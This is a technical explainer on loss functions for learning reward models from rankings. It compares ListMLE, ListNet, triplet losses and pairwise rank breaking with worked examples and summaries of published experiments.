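If the data are rankings, someone has to invent the target scores. Giving A, B and C targets of 3, 2 and 1 yields target probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model's probabilities are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, so training pushes A up and B down by 0.420 and doesn't push C. Targets of 6, 4 and 2 give the same ranking, but the target probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so training now pushes C down too. If the targets are far enough apart, A's target probability is practically 1 and the loss is nearly the same as the loss for the first step of ListMLE.

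### The case for ListMLE in 2008

Xia and colleagues argued that researchers should judge a ranking loss by its mathematical properties as well as its results. They compared ListMLE with ListNet and RankCosine, which measures the angle between the lists of predicted and target scores.

| | ListMLE | ListNet (all orders) | RankCosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sound | Yes | No | No |
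| Convex | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost for n items | Proportional to n | Proportional to n! × n | Proportional to n |

A loss is *consistent* in their sense if minimising it on unlimited data leads to the most probable ranking. They proved that all three losses are consistent under a demanding condition. There must be a true order of the items, and for any two items next to each other in that order, every ranking that puts them in the right order must be more probable than the same ranking with those two swapped.

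A *sound* loss penalises wrong orders more than right ones and keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the right order. ListNet's loss is not sound because it is lowest at the invented target gap and rises beyond it. Xia and colleagues illustrated soundness with two items, but for two items ListMLE is the same pairwise logistic loss that RankNet uses, so this is no reason to prefer a list-wise loss to RankNet. Whether ListNet's behaviour is a fault in a reward model is also debatable, because a target gap stops the scores from drifting apart indefinitely, which matters when reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps.

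*Convexity* means that the loss, as a function of the scores, has no local minima where training could get stuck. The same is true of the loss as a function of the model's weights if the scorer is linear, as it was for Xia and colleagues. This guarantee doesn't extend to a reward model built on a language model, because its scores are a complicated function of its weights.

Their first experiment used artificial data. Each list had 15 random points in a square, ranked by the value of $x_1 + 10x_2$ plus a tiny amount of noise. There were 100 lists each for training, validation and testing. Accuracy was the share of test lists that the method put in exactly the right order. ListMLE averaged 0.92 over 20 runs from different starting weights. ListNet averaged between 0.767 and 0.917, depending on which of five formulas turned positions into target scores, and RankCosine between 0.047 and 0.917.

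The best version of ListNet did as well as ListMLE, within the variation between runs. ListMLE's main advantage was that it didn't require choosing a formula. All the ListNet versions also scored almost perfectly on a second measure that depended only on where the true top item was ranked, so the differences were mainly in whether the rest of the list was in exactly the right order.

The second experiment used OHSUMED, a standard collection of 106 search queries with 16,140 judged query–document pairs. ListMLE did best overall. On NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the results, it beat the runner-up by more than five points when only the first result counted, though that difference was not statistically significant. Its smaller leads at several cut-offs further down the list, including the top five and top ten, were statistically significant.

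People had graded the OHSUMED documents as definitely relevant, possibly relevant or not relevant. Each query had about 150 documents, so three grades left most of the order within each list undetermined. ListMLE needs a complete order, so Xia and colleagues picked one at random from those that fitted the grades. Much of the training signal was therefore arbitrary. Suppose a person put A first and tied B and C. Averaging the loss over both possible orders would pull the scores of B and C together, as RankNet does when it gives a tied pair a target probability of one half. Training on a single random order instead pushes one score above the other, even though the person tied them.

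Neither experiment included a pairwise method. Xia and colleagues based their claim that list-wise methods usually beat pairwise ones on earlier work, including Cao and colleagues' report that ListNet outperformed pairwise methods. The two experiments support ListMLE over other list-wise losses, but they don't show whether it beats RankNet.

### Stopping after the first few choices

ListMLE gives every choice in the ranking the same weight. This seems wrong for a search engine, because a mistake in positions 80 and 81 doesn't affect users. A follow-up paper, *Statistical Consistency of Top-k Ranking* (Xia, Liu and Li, 2009), cited a survey in which 62% of search users clicked only on first-page results. The paper's fix, top-k ListMLE, keeps the first $k$ choices and drops the rest of the sum. Lower-ranked items still count as competitors because they appear in the denominator of each remaining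 fraction. With $k = 1$, the only information the loss uses from the ranking is which item came first.

The repair also has a theoretical justification, because fitting the whole list can put the wrong item at the top. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C, 30% rank them B, A, C, and 30% rank them C, B, A. A is the most common first choice, but the scores that minimise the ListMLE loss give B a 51% chance of coming first, A 36% and C 13%. Top-1 ListMLE gives A 40% and the others 30% each, which matches the proportions of first choices in the data.

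Xia, Liu and Li use an example of this form to show that a full-list loss can be inconsistent for the top position. Whether this inconsistency counts as a failure depends on what the scores are for. In this example, 60% of people prefer B to A and 70% prefer B to C, so it is reasonable for a reward model to score B highest.

They tested the repair on three search collections, measuring NDCG for the top ten results (higher is better). RankBoost and Ranking SVM are pairwise methods that do not use the logistic loss.

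| Method | OHSUMED | TD2003 | TD2004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ListMLE, full list | 0.446 | 0.261 | 0.356 |
| Top-1 ListMLE | 0.447 | 0.314 | 0.451 |
| Top-3 ListMLE | 0.445 | 0.343 | 0.458 |
| Top-10 ListMLE | 0.444 | 0.378 | 0.472 |
| RankBoost | 0.435 | 0.285 | 0.471 |
| Ranking SVM | 0.441 | 0.341 | 0.420 |

On TD2003 and TD2004, the original ListMLE did worse than both pairwise methods, which the 2008 experiments could not have shown. Limiting the loss to the first ten choices made ListMLE match or beat both. Limiting it to the first choice helped less, and on TD2003 this top-1 version was also worse than the top-10 version at getting the first result right (0.40 against 0.50). The later choices evidently contain useful information even when only the first result matters.

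Xia, Liu and Li take the gains as support for their theory, but random tie-breaking may also have contributed. Documents in TD2003 and TD2004 have only two grades, so many terms in the full loss depend on an arbitrary order among documents with the same grade. However, OHSUMED also had many ties, and the repair made no difference there. Ties are a smaller concern for a reward model whose annotators have ranked four to nine responses.

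Top-k ListMLE also lets developers in that setting train on partial rankings, because it uses their exact likelihood. If annotators order only their favourite three of eight responses, developers don't have to invent an order for the other five.

### Giving early choices more weight

*Position-Aware ListMLE* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) keeps every choice but multiplies each one's loss by a weight that decreases down the list. It starts from an example with five documents. One set of scores swaps the top two documents and gets the rest right, and another gets the top two right and reverses the bottom three. The second set has the higher NDCG, at about 0.99 against 0.87, but the first has the lower ListMLE loss, at 3.21 against 4.72.

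For their experiments, Lan and colleagues gave choice $i$ in a list of $n$ documents a weight of $2^{n-i}-1$. With five documents the weights are 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. In their own example, these weights still give a lower loss to the scores that swap the top two documents (27.8) than to those that reverse the bottom three (29.2). They do say that the first weight must be far larger than the others. Raising it from 15 to 22, with the other weights unchanged, would be enough to change which loss is lower.

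The weighted version of ListMLE was tested on two search collections that come with complete rankings, so ties were not an issue. One had about 1,700 queries with some 700 documents each, and the other about 800 queries with some 1,000 documents each. The weighted version improved NDCG for the top ten results by 0.95% and 0.54% over ordinary ListMLE. These gains are small for such a drastic change. In lists this long, the first choice gets about half of the total weight and the first ten get 99.9%, so the method nearly ignores everything after the tenth position. Its lead over ListNet was smaller, at 0.85% and 0.22%, which means that ListNet slightly outperformed ordinary ListMLE on both collections, the reverse of the 2008 result.

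## What does a triplet loss learn, and can it recover a preference?

A model trained with a triplet loss learns which items are similar, but similarity alone doesn't show which items people prefer. The model can recover a preference only when one of the three items in each triplet represents what people want.

The loss comes from metric learning, which trains a network to place items in a space so that the distance between two items reflects how different they are. An item's position in that space is its embedding. Each term of the loss uses an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ that should lie near the anchor, and a negative $n$ that should lie further away. If $d$ is the distance and $m$ is the margin, the loss is

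$$L = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big).$$

The loss is zero when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin. Many papers use the squared distance instead.

Suppose A, B and C lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line. B is the anchor, A is the positive, C is the negative and the margin is 0.5. B is 1 away from A and 2 away from C, so the sum is 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the loss is zero. If C were at 2.2, it would still be further from B than A is, but only by 0.2, and the loss would be 0.3. The margin also stops a network from reaching zero loss by putting every item in the same place.

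Triplets can come from class labels, with two items from one class and the third from another, or from people's judgements. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multiview Representation Learning from Crowdsourced Triplet Comparisons*, distinguish two ways of asking people. A one-sided question fixes one item, B, as the anchor and asks whether it is more like A or C. A double-sided question asks which two of the three items are most alike. Its answer is equivalent to two one-sided answers, one with each chosen item as the anchor.

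Lu and colleagues prefer these questions to asking whether two objects are similar, because people differ in how alike two things must be before they call them "similar". The answers still depend on which features people compare. In their example with three photographs of dogs, the middle dog is closer to one neighbour in colour and to the other in face shape. Likewise, two responses from a language model could be alike in tone but differ in whether they are correct.

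Stochastic triplet embedding, a logistic version of the triplet loss, does have a probability model. The probability that the anchor is closer to the positive is the sigmoid of $d(a,n)^2 - d(a,p)^2$. In the example, the squared distances are 1 and 4, so the probability is 0.95. *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (2019) covers a wider class of models, in which any similar curve that treats the two answers symmetrically can replace the sigmoid. For double-sided questions, Lu and colleagues apply a softmax to the negatives of the three squared distances, which here gives A and B a 95% chance of being the chosen pair.

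### Reversing the order without changing the loss

Flipping the sign of every position puts A, B and C at 0, −1 and −3. B is still 1 away from A and 2 away from C, so the loss is still zero. But if the positions are scores, the flip turns C from the best response into the worst. The flip leaves any loss that depends only on distances unchanged, because a reflection preserves all distances. The logistic version, for example, still gives a probability of 0.95.

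More triplets don't solve the problem. *Some theory for ordinal embedding* (2015) considers points that fill a connected region more and more densely, with the answer to every triplet question known. In the limit, the answers determine the arrangement only up to a similarity transformation, so it can still be shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019) puts the number of triplets needed for this at roughly $nd\log n$, for $n$ items in $d$ dimensions. With fewer, even the shape of the arrangement is uncertain. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026), restricting the points to a sphere, as many text embeddings do, removes the freedom to shift and rescale but leaves rotations and reflections.

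If responses lay on a line and quality rose steadily from one end to the other, a single preference judgement such as "A is better than C" would settle which end is better. In a space with many dimensions, quality could rise in any direction, or peak somewhere in the middle if, say, people like responses of moderate length. Similarity judgements can help build the space, but finding the good responses in it requires preference data.

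### Similar words and opposite opinions

*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tested how well similarity between texts predicts preference. It used 11 datasets in which people wrote an opinion on a political or social question and rated other statements about it. In each triplet, the anchor was a person's own text, the positive was a statement they rated higher, and the negative was one they rated lower. Sentence-T5-XL, a ready-made text embedding model, placed the preferred statement closer to the anchor in 65.2% of triplets. Three other widely used models did so in 57.8% to 60.4% of triplets.

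Blair and colleagues then had a language model write two new statements for each of 875 anchors. One expressed the same opinion in different words, and the other reversed the opinion while keeping most of the wording, for example by changing "legal" to "illegal". Accuracy fell to 48.3% for Sentence-T5-XL and to 26.7%, 8.2% and 6.3% for the other three models. The researchers conclude that most of the apparent success on real statements came from wording, because people who share an opinion often express it in similar words.

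### When the anchor is the ideal

Unlike B on the line, each anchor in that experiment represents what a person wants. This is the idea behind the psychologist Coombs's ideal-point model, in which each person has an ideal point in the space and prefers whichever item lies closer to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that political scientists and psychometricians have long used such models.

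If $a$ is the ideal, we can define the score of a response as $s(x) = -d(a,x)$. The triplet loss then becomes

$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - (s_p - s_n)\big),$$

which is a hinge loss on the score gap. A reflection now does no harm, because it moves the ideal along with the responses and the distances between them stay the same. But the judgement that one response is closer to the ideal than another is itself a preference judgement. The triplet loss recovers the preference here because the data already contain it.

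The running example fits this form. If A, B and C are at distances of 1, 0 and 2 from the ideal, their scores are −1, 0 and −2. Adding 2 to each gives the example's scores of 1, 2 and 0 and leaves the gaps unchanged. With a margin of 1, the hinge loss and the pairwise logistic loss compare as follows.

| Judgement | Score gap | Hinge loss | Hinge push | Logistic loss | Logistic push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
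| A over B | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| A over C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

The hinge loss pushes A up by 1, pushes B down by 1 and leaves C unchanged. Moving the scores directly by these amounts gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. Every gap is now at least 1, so the hinge loss is zero and training stops. The pairwise logistic loss would keep falling if the gaps grew.

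The hinge stops widening the gap between two scores once it reaches the margin, whereas RankNet can keep widening it without limit when people always agree. But the hinge has no probability model, so the gap doesn't reflect how divided people are. Suppose the margin is 1 and seven people out of ten prefer A to B. Widening A's lead up to 1 lowers the loss on seven judgements and raises it on three, so the total falls. Beyond 1, the seven losses are already zero and the other three keep growing, so the total rises. The best gap is therefore exactly 1, as it would be for any majority short of unanimity.

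| Share preferring A | Best gap, logistic loss | Best gap, hinge with margin 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | Anything from −1 to 1 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 100% | No finite value | Anything from 1 upwards |

The developer chooses the margin, and doubling it doubles the best gap between two scores, so the margin sets the scale of the scores. Reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of these gaps, but the hinge would give a 51% majority the same gap as a 90% one, at least where the network can fit each pair separately.

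A loss can include a margin without becoming a hinge. *APLOT* (2025) subtracts a margin from the score gap inside the pairwise logistic loss. With a margin of 1, the loss for A over C rises from 0.313 to 0.693 and the push from 0.269 to 0.5. The push still fades gradually as the gap widens and never reaches zero.

### Learning where the ideal is

Preference data usually doesn't include the ideal response, so researchers have to estimate it or find a substitute. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) learns both ideal points and the space that contains them from ordinary pairwise comparisons. Each person's ideal is a weighted mixture of a few shared prototypes. In one version, the loss depends on the difference between two responses' squared distances from that ideal.

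They trained this version with a hinge loss on human comparisons of summaries. It predicted about 59% of new choices correctly, against 61.7% for an earlier method that needed a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters. PAL has only 594,000 trained parameters and uses embeddings from a ready-made model with about 105 million. For generated images, they used a logistic loss and measured closeness by angle instead of distance. This version scored 70.0% on pairs that didn't overlap with its training data, against 68.0% for PickScore, an established reward model for images. The two experiments don't show whether the hinge or the logistic loss is better, because the data and the measure of closeness also differed.

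Blair and colleagues didn't have to learn the ideal points because they used each participant's own text as the anchor, which is reasonable since participants wrote the texts to state their views. The researchers tried two ways of making distances reflect agreement, both with a logistic loss. The first was to fine-tune Sentence-T5-XL on artificial triplets in which similarity of wording conflicted with similarity of opinion. This raised accuracy on the 875 hard triplets from 48.3% to 80.0%, but accuracy on real statements only from 65.2% to 68.6%.

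The second method left the embedding model unchanged and used participants' votes on each topic to learn a linear map into 20 dimensions. Scoring statements by their squared distance from the participant's text there gave 77.6% on real statements and 81.1% on the hard triplets, though it wasn't trained on any hard triplets. Replacing the distance with an inner product, which doesn't peak at the participant's text, gave 77.9% and 73.3%. The squared distance, or ideal-point form, therefore made no real difference to predicting actual votes, but it helped when wording and opinion conflicted. The large gain on real statements came from having votes on the topic.

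Another substitute for the ideal is a summary of everything people have preferred so far. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) applied this idea to simulated robots in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*. People compare trajectories, which are records of a robot's states and actions over a stretch of time. The method, SARA, sorts the trajectories into winners and losers and discards the record of which was compared with which. It then trains a network with SimCLR, a relative of the triplet loss that uses a softmax instead of a hinge. The loss pulls summaries of different groups of winners together and pushes them away from summaries of losers. A new trajectory's reward is its similarity to the summary of all the winners.

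Rajaram and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 40% of the labels. SARA's results stayed stable with up to 20% corrupted, whereas some other methods lost as much as 73% of their performance on some datasets. Across 24 combinations of task and condition, SARA's advantage over every other method was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Its anchor is justified if winners have something in common that losers lack. But winning a comparison only means beating one other item. If the data were A over B and B over C, B would be in both the winning and losing sets, and the method would not record that B lost to A and beat C.

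*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) shows that a loss on pairwise preferences can exactly match SimCLR's contrastive loss when the representations are suitably normalised.

### Similarity first, preference second

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the reflection problem by learning an embedding from similarity judgements and a reward from preferences. People watch three robot trajectories and pick the two that are most alike. A triplet loss uses their answers to train the embedding, and a reward model on top of it then learns from pairwise preferences with the usual logistic loss. One embedding could serve many people's reward models if they agree on what matters, such as how close a cup of coffee passes to a laptop, even when they want different things from the robot.

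Neither of the two similar trajectories is a natural anchor, because the question is symmetric between them. Bobu and colleagues therefore use each as the anchor in turn and add the two losses. This is sound because both comparisons follow directly from the answer.

The first tests of SIRL used a program in place of people, on a small grid world and a simulated robot arm. The program judged similarity by four features, such as the distance to a laptop, and the robot had to learn these features from raw data with up to 2,037 numbers per trajectory. Rival methods trained their embeddings on as many preference judgements as SIRL had similarity judgements. With 1,000 judgements, SIRL's embedding predicted the four features better than any rival's, and reward models built on it were more accurate across 20 sets of preferences. With only 100 judgements on the robot arm, the version of SIRL without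 pre-training did no better than chance.

In a user study by Bobu and colleagues, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions and then 100 preference questions about the robot arm. SIRL predicted the true features about twice as well as a random, untrained embedding (p < 0.0001). The reward models were also more accurate with SIRL, both for users whose similarity judgements had helped to train the embedding (p = 0.025) and for users whose judgements had been left out (p = 0.043).

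The human study is weaker evidence than the simulations. It compared SIRL only with the random embedding, so it doesn't show that similarity questions are a better use of people's time than more preference questions. Bobu and colleagues also told the users which two features mattered, and say they almost "engineered" the users' idea of similarity. Some users still found it hard to weigh one feature against the other.

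### Assuming that unlabelled behaviour is good

A robot in training produces far more trajectories than people can judge. *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2023) uses the unlabelled trajectories as anchors in a triplet loss. For each pair that a judge has compared, the preferred trajectory is the positive and the rejected one is the negative. The distance between two trajectories is the distance between their lists of predicted rewards, with one reward for each step. The loss therefore makes the predicted rewards of an unlabelled trajectory more like those of the preferred trajectory than those of the rejected one.

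This amounts to assuming that people would like any trajectory they haven't judged, which Verma and colleagues acknowledge and call optimistic. The assumption is hard to justify, because whether someone has judged a trajectory is no evidence of its quality, and a robot's early attempts are mostly bad. It may become less wrong as the robot improves.

The triplet term alone also can't determine which trajectory is better. Suppose each trajectory has one step, and the predicted rewards are 5 for the anchor, 4 for the winner and 1 for the loser. Flipping all the signs gives −5, −4 and −1, which preserves the distances but ranks the loser above the winner. The full method avoids this by combining the standard pairwise logistic loss with the triplet term, which gets half the weight of the logistic loss. A third term makes distances in the reward model's internal representation match the number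 of steps the robot needs to get from one state to another.

Verma and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, using a program to supply the preferences. In the first, a four-legged robot learned to walk. PEBBLE, an existing method that uses only the logistic loss, reached a total reward of about 400, while the new method came close to the total of about 980 reached by a robot trained on the true reward. In the second, a robot arm learned to sweep an object into a hole, and the new method succeeded almost every time. SURF, which also uses unlabelled trajectories but guesses their labels, had a published success rate of about 75% with the same amount of feedback.

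On these tasks, the triplet term and the step-counting term each improved on PEBBLE when used alone, and the two together did best. But Verma and colleagues didn't try other anchors, so the triplet term's benefit may have come from training on more trajectories rather than from assuming those trajectories were good.

### The model's own response as the anchor

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds a triplet loss, with a weight of 0.1, to direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It applies the pairwise logistic loss to an implicit score, which measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. The new method also gives more weight to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that seem to matter most.

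The positive is the preferred response, the negative is the rejected one, and the anchor is a response that the model generates during training. In one of their examples, the preferred answer to a question about a headache recommends seeing a doctor promptly, the rejected one suggests casually taking painkillers, and the model's own answer is somewhere in between. The loss is meant to pull the model's answer towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one.

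They removed each part in turn when training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Higher scores are better.

| Measure | Starting model | Full method | No triplet loss | Equal token weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 63.4 | 65.4 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Maths | 77.7 | 80.7 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Reasoning | 26.6 | 34.6 | 32.0 | 30.5 |
| Code | 28.0 | 33.0 | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| Following instructions | 51.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 58.0 |
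| Reliability | 76.8 | 86.8 | 83.0 | 80.0 |

Removing the triplet loss lowered performance by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Removing the token weights lowered it by as much or more on every measure, so the triplet loss contributed less. The results don't include the variation between training runs, which makes the smallest differences hard to interpret. The full method takes about twice as long to train as DPO, mainly because of the token weights.

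The anchor in this method is the response that training is supposed to improve, so it is not an ideal. No one has judged which of the other two responses it resembles more. The distance is also a poor measure of likeness, because it compares, token by token, how much training has changed the probability of each token in the responses. Two unrelated words have a distance of zero if training has changed their probabilities by the same amount.

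With this distance, the triplet term also can't start the training. At first no probability has changed, so all the distances are zero. The loss equals the margin, but its gradient is zero because the distances are squared. The DPO term therefore has to move the model first. It also provides the direction, because reversing the sign of every change doesn't change the triplet term.

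## What is lost when a ranking is broken into pairs?

Breaking a ranking into all its pairs makes the learned scores slightly less precise, but it doesn't bias them if the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. Keeping only some of the pairs, such as the best response against the worst, can bias the scores badly.

Rank breaking means turning a ranking into pairwise comparisons and training on them as if they were independent, as InstructGPT's developers did. To see what is lost, we can compare ListMLE with the pairwise logistic loss summed over all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs in each ranking, using the same $n$ rankings of $K$ responses for both.

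### Why all the pairs together give the right scores

Suppose three responses A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, where a strength is the exponential of a score. Under Plackett–Luce, the six possible orders have these probabilities:

| Order | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 |

A comes before C with probability 0.8, so the odds are 4 to 1, just as if people had compared A and C alone. With enough data, the average loss on this pair is lowest when the score gap is $\log 4$, its true value. The same is true of the other two pairs, so the true scores minimise each of the three losses and therefore their sum. The three comparisons are dependent because they come from one ranking, but this doesn't change the result, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when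 the terms are dependent.

*A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) proves that both methods are consistent when a growing set of items appears in many rankings, which may differ in length. The conditions include bounded scores and enough overlap between rankings to connect all the items. The paper also shows that the pairwise loss is lowest when each item's average rank in the data equals the average rank that the model predicts for it.

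The pairwise loss ignores some of the information in a full ranking. Suppose half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every response has an average rank of 2, so the pairwise loss gives all three the same score. ListMLE gives B a strength 1.41 times that of the other two. If all three were equally strong, B would win a third of the first choices and half of the second choices in which it remained. Here it wins none of the first choices and all of the second, and the surplus in the second outweighs the shortfall in the first. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of reward learning for robots, similarly says that rank breaking keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure.

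### Why the pairs are not independent

If three responses A, B and C are equally good, A beats B half the time and beats C half the time. But in two thirds of the rankings where A beats B, A also beats C. The second win partly repeats the first because both depend on the same noisy impression of A.

A ranking also can't be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, whereas three independent comparisons can. In the running example, where A, B and C score 1, 2 and 0, treating the pairs as independent gives circular results a combined probability of 13%.

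Because of this dependence, InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data when its developers shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset. They therefore kept all the pairs from each ranking together in one training batch.

### What the theory says about the two losses

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared the two losses for a simplified reward model that scores each prompt and response with a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. This is like freezing a language model and training only a new final layer. They assume that the true reward has the same form and that the rankings follow Plackett–Luce.

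They measured the error by how far the estimated score gaps are from the true ones, averaged over all the pairs in the data. Leaving out a regularisation term and constant factors, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the errors are at most

$$\text{ListMLE: } \sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma_K^2\, n}}, \qquad \text{all pairs: } \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma_2^2\, n}}.$$

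The numbers $\gamma_K$ and $\gamma_2$ get smaller as the largest possible score grows. In both bounds, $n$ is the number of rankings, so a ranking of nine responses counts as one observation, not as 36 pairs. Both error bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so four times as many rankings halve them.

The factor $K^4$ makes the ListMLE bound 16 times larger than the pairwise bound when K is 4 and 81 times larger when K is 9. This doesn't show that the pairwise loss is more accurate, because these are upper bounds and the actual errors may be smaller. Zhu and colleagues think the factor probably comes from a loose proof.

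Their large-sample result, however, favors ListMLE. As $n$ grows, the errors of both methods approach a normal distribution, and ListMLE's errors have the smaller variance. This follows from the classical result that, when the probability model is correct, maximum likelihood has the lowest large-sample variance among a broad class of estimators that includes the pairwise one. The pairwise loss replaces the ranking's exact likelihood with a product of the pairs' separate probabilities.

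They checked this in a simulation with rankings of four and nine responses. They drew each response's three features and the true feature weights from a normal distribution, then generated between 10 and 500 rankings. Both methods converged on the true weights, but ListMLE had the smaller error, and the difference was larger for nine responses than for four. The simulated rankings followed Plackett–Luce exactly, so the results confirm the theory but are weak evidence of how the methods compare on human rankings.

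### How large is the difference?

The theorem doesn't give the amount by which ListMLE's variance is smaller. For equally good responses, we can calculate it from the slope and curvature of each loss. We give the K responses weights $v_1,\dots,v_K$ that sum to 0 and whose squares sum to 1. The aim is to estimate the weighted sum of their scores, which could be a multiple of the gap between two scores.

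For ListMLE, the variance is one over the curvature. At a choice among $m$ equally good responses, the curvature equals the variance of those responses' weights, which is on average $(m-1)/(m(K-1))$. Summing from $m=2$ to $m=K$ gives $(K-H)/(K-1)$, where $H = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$. The variance from one ranking's worth of information is therefore $(K-1)/(K-H)$.

For the pairwise loss, each pair adds $(v_i-v_j)^2/4$ to the curvature, for a total of $K/4$. Because the pairs are dependent, we also need the variance of the slope. A response in position $r$ has won $K-r$ comparisons and lost $r-1$. Each win raises its score by $1/2$ and each loss lowers it by the same amount, so the total push is $(K+1-2r)/2$. The slope is the sum of these pushes weighted by $v_i$, and its variance over random orders is $K(K+1)/12$. Dividing this by the square of the curvature gives $4(K+1)/(3K)$.

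The relative efficiency of the pairwise loss is ListMLE's variance divided by its own:

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{4(K+1)(K-H)}.$$

| K | Relative efficiency | Extra rankings needed to match ListMLE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | None |
| 3 | 96% | 4% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% |
| 9 | 88% | 14% |
| Very large | 75% | 33% |

The same ratio applies to every weight in a linear reward model of the kind Zhu and colleagues studied, if the true scores are equal. InstructGPT used rankings of four to nine responses, and even with nine, the typical error is only about 7% larger. In Han and Xu's simulations, the standard deviation of the pairwise estimates was also "just slightly larger" than that of the full-likelihood estimates.

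More efficiency can be lost when the scores differ. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the relative efficiency for the gap between A and C is still 96%. But if one of nine responses is so weak that it nearly always comes last, and the other eight are equally good, the efficiency for the weak response's score falls to 65%. In the rare rankings where this response comes first, the pairwise loss counts eight surprising wins, whereas ListMLE counts one surprising choice. For a response so strong that it nearly always comes first, the pairwise loss estimates the score as precisely as ListMLE does.

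### Recovering the precision with weights

Much of the lost precision comes from giving every pair the same weight. For a choice among $m$ equally good responses, ListMLE pushes the winner up by $1-1/m$ and each of the others down by $1/m$, while the pairwise loss pushes the winner up by $(m-1)/2$ and each of the others down by $1/2$. Multiplying the pairwise pushes by $2/m$ makes them identical to ListMLE's.

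A developer could therefore keep the pairwise loss and weight each pair by $2/m$, where $m$ is the number of responses still available when the person chose the better of the two. In a ranking of three, the two pairs that include the winner get a weight of 2/3 and the remaining pair gets a weight of 1. These weights restore full large-sample efficiency when the responses are equally good. In the example with one very weak response among nine, they raise it from 65% to 95%. The estimates remain consistent under Plackett–Luce because all the pairs within each choice have the same weight.

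Statisticians have studied such weights in more general settings. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) represents a way of breaking rankings as a graph, with points for the positions in the ranking and weighted lines between pairs of positions. A composite marginal likelihood multiplies the probabilities of parts of the data as if the parts were independent. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, also reject equal treatment of the pairs, warning that naive rank breaking can be inconsistent. They propose an estimator whose weights depend on which comparisons the data contain.

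With a pairwise loss, the weights also determine how much long rankings count relative to short ones. A ranking of nine has six times as many pairs as a ranking of four, so it gets six times the weight if we add up the losses. If we divide each ranking's loss by its number of pairs, both rankings get the same weight. When the responses are equally good and the pairs within each ranking are weighted equally, we get the most precise estimate by giving the ranking of nine three times the total weight. ListMLE's likelihood sets the balance automatically, unless the developer divides each ranking's loss by its length.

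### The pairs exaggerate how much the data show

A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one dataset to another. With an ordinary likelihood, we can calculate it from the curvature of the loss alone, because the curvature equals the variance of the slope. Han and Xu point out that this equality fails for the pairwise loss when rankings are broken into pairs. For $K$ equally good responses, the curvature is $K/4$ and the variance of the slope is $K(K+1)/12$. Treating the pairs as independent therefore understates the variance of the scores by a factor of $(K+1)/3$.

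| K | Pairs in the ranking | True variance divided by reported variance | How often a "95%" interval contains the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 | 91% |
| 4 | 6 | 1.67 | 87% |
| 9 | 36 | 3.33 | 72% |

This error is much larger than the loss of efficiency. With nine responses, the estimates are nearly as good as ListMLE's, but their reported standard errors are little more than half the correct size, because the 36 pairs contain only as much information as about 11 independent comparisons.

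The remedy is to treat each ranking as the unit of data. One way is to sum the gradients of all the pairs in each ranking and measure how these sums vary across rankings. Another is to resample whole rankings, refit the model each time and see how much the scores change. Han and Xu derive a formula for the correct variance that involves at most three items at a time. They recommend the pairwise method partly because the corresponding formula for the full likelihood requires going through every possible order, which takes 720 times as much work for eight items. Only the exact full-likelihood formula requires this. The ListMLE loss takes little compute, and its curvature on the observed rankings gives an approximate variance without listing all the orders.

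*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field from a statistical perspective, describes valid uncertainty estimates for reward models built on language models as a largely open problem. According to the survey, ranking theory usually deals with a fixed set of items, whereas a reward model has to score newly generated responses to many different prompts. Annotators also differ from one another, and developers often choose the next comparisons based on earlier results.

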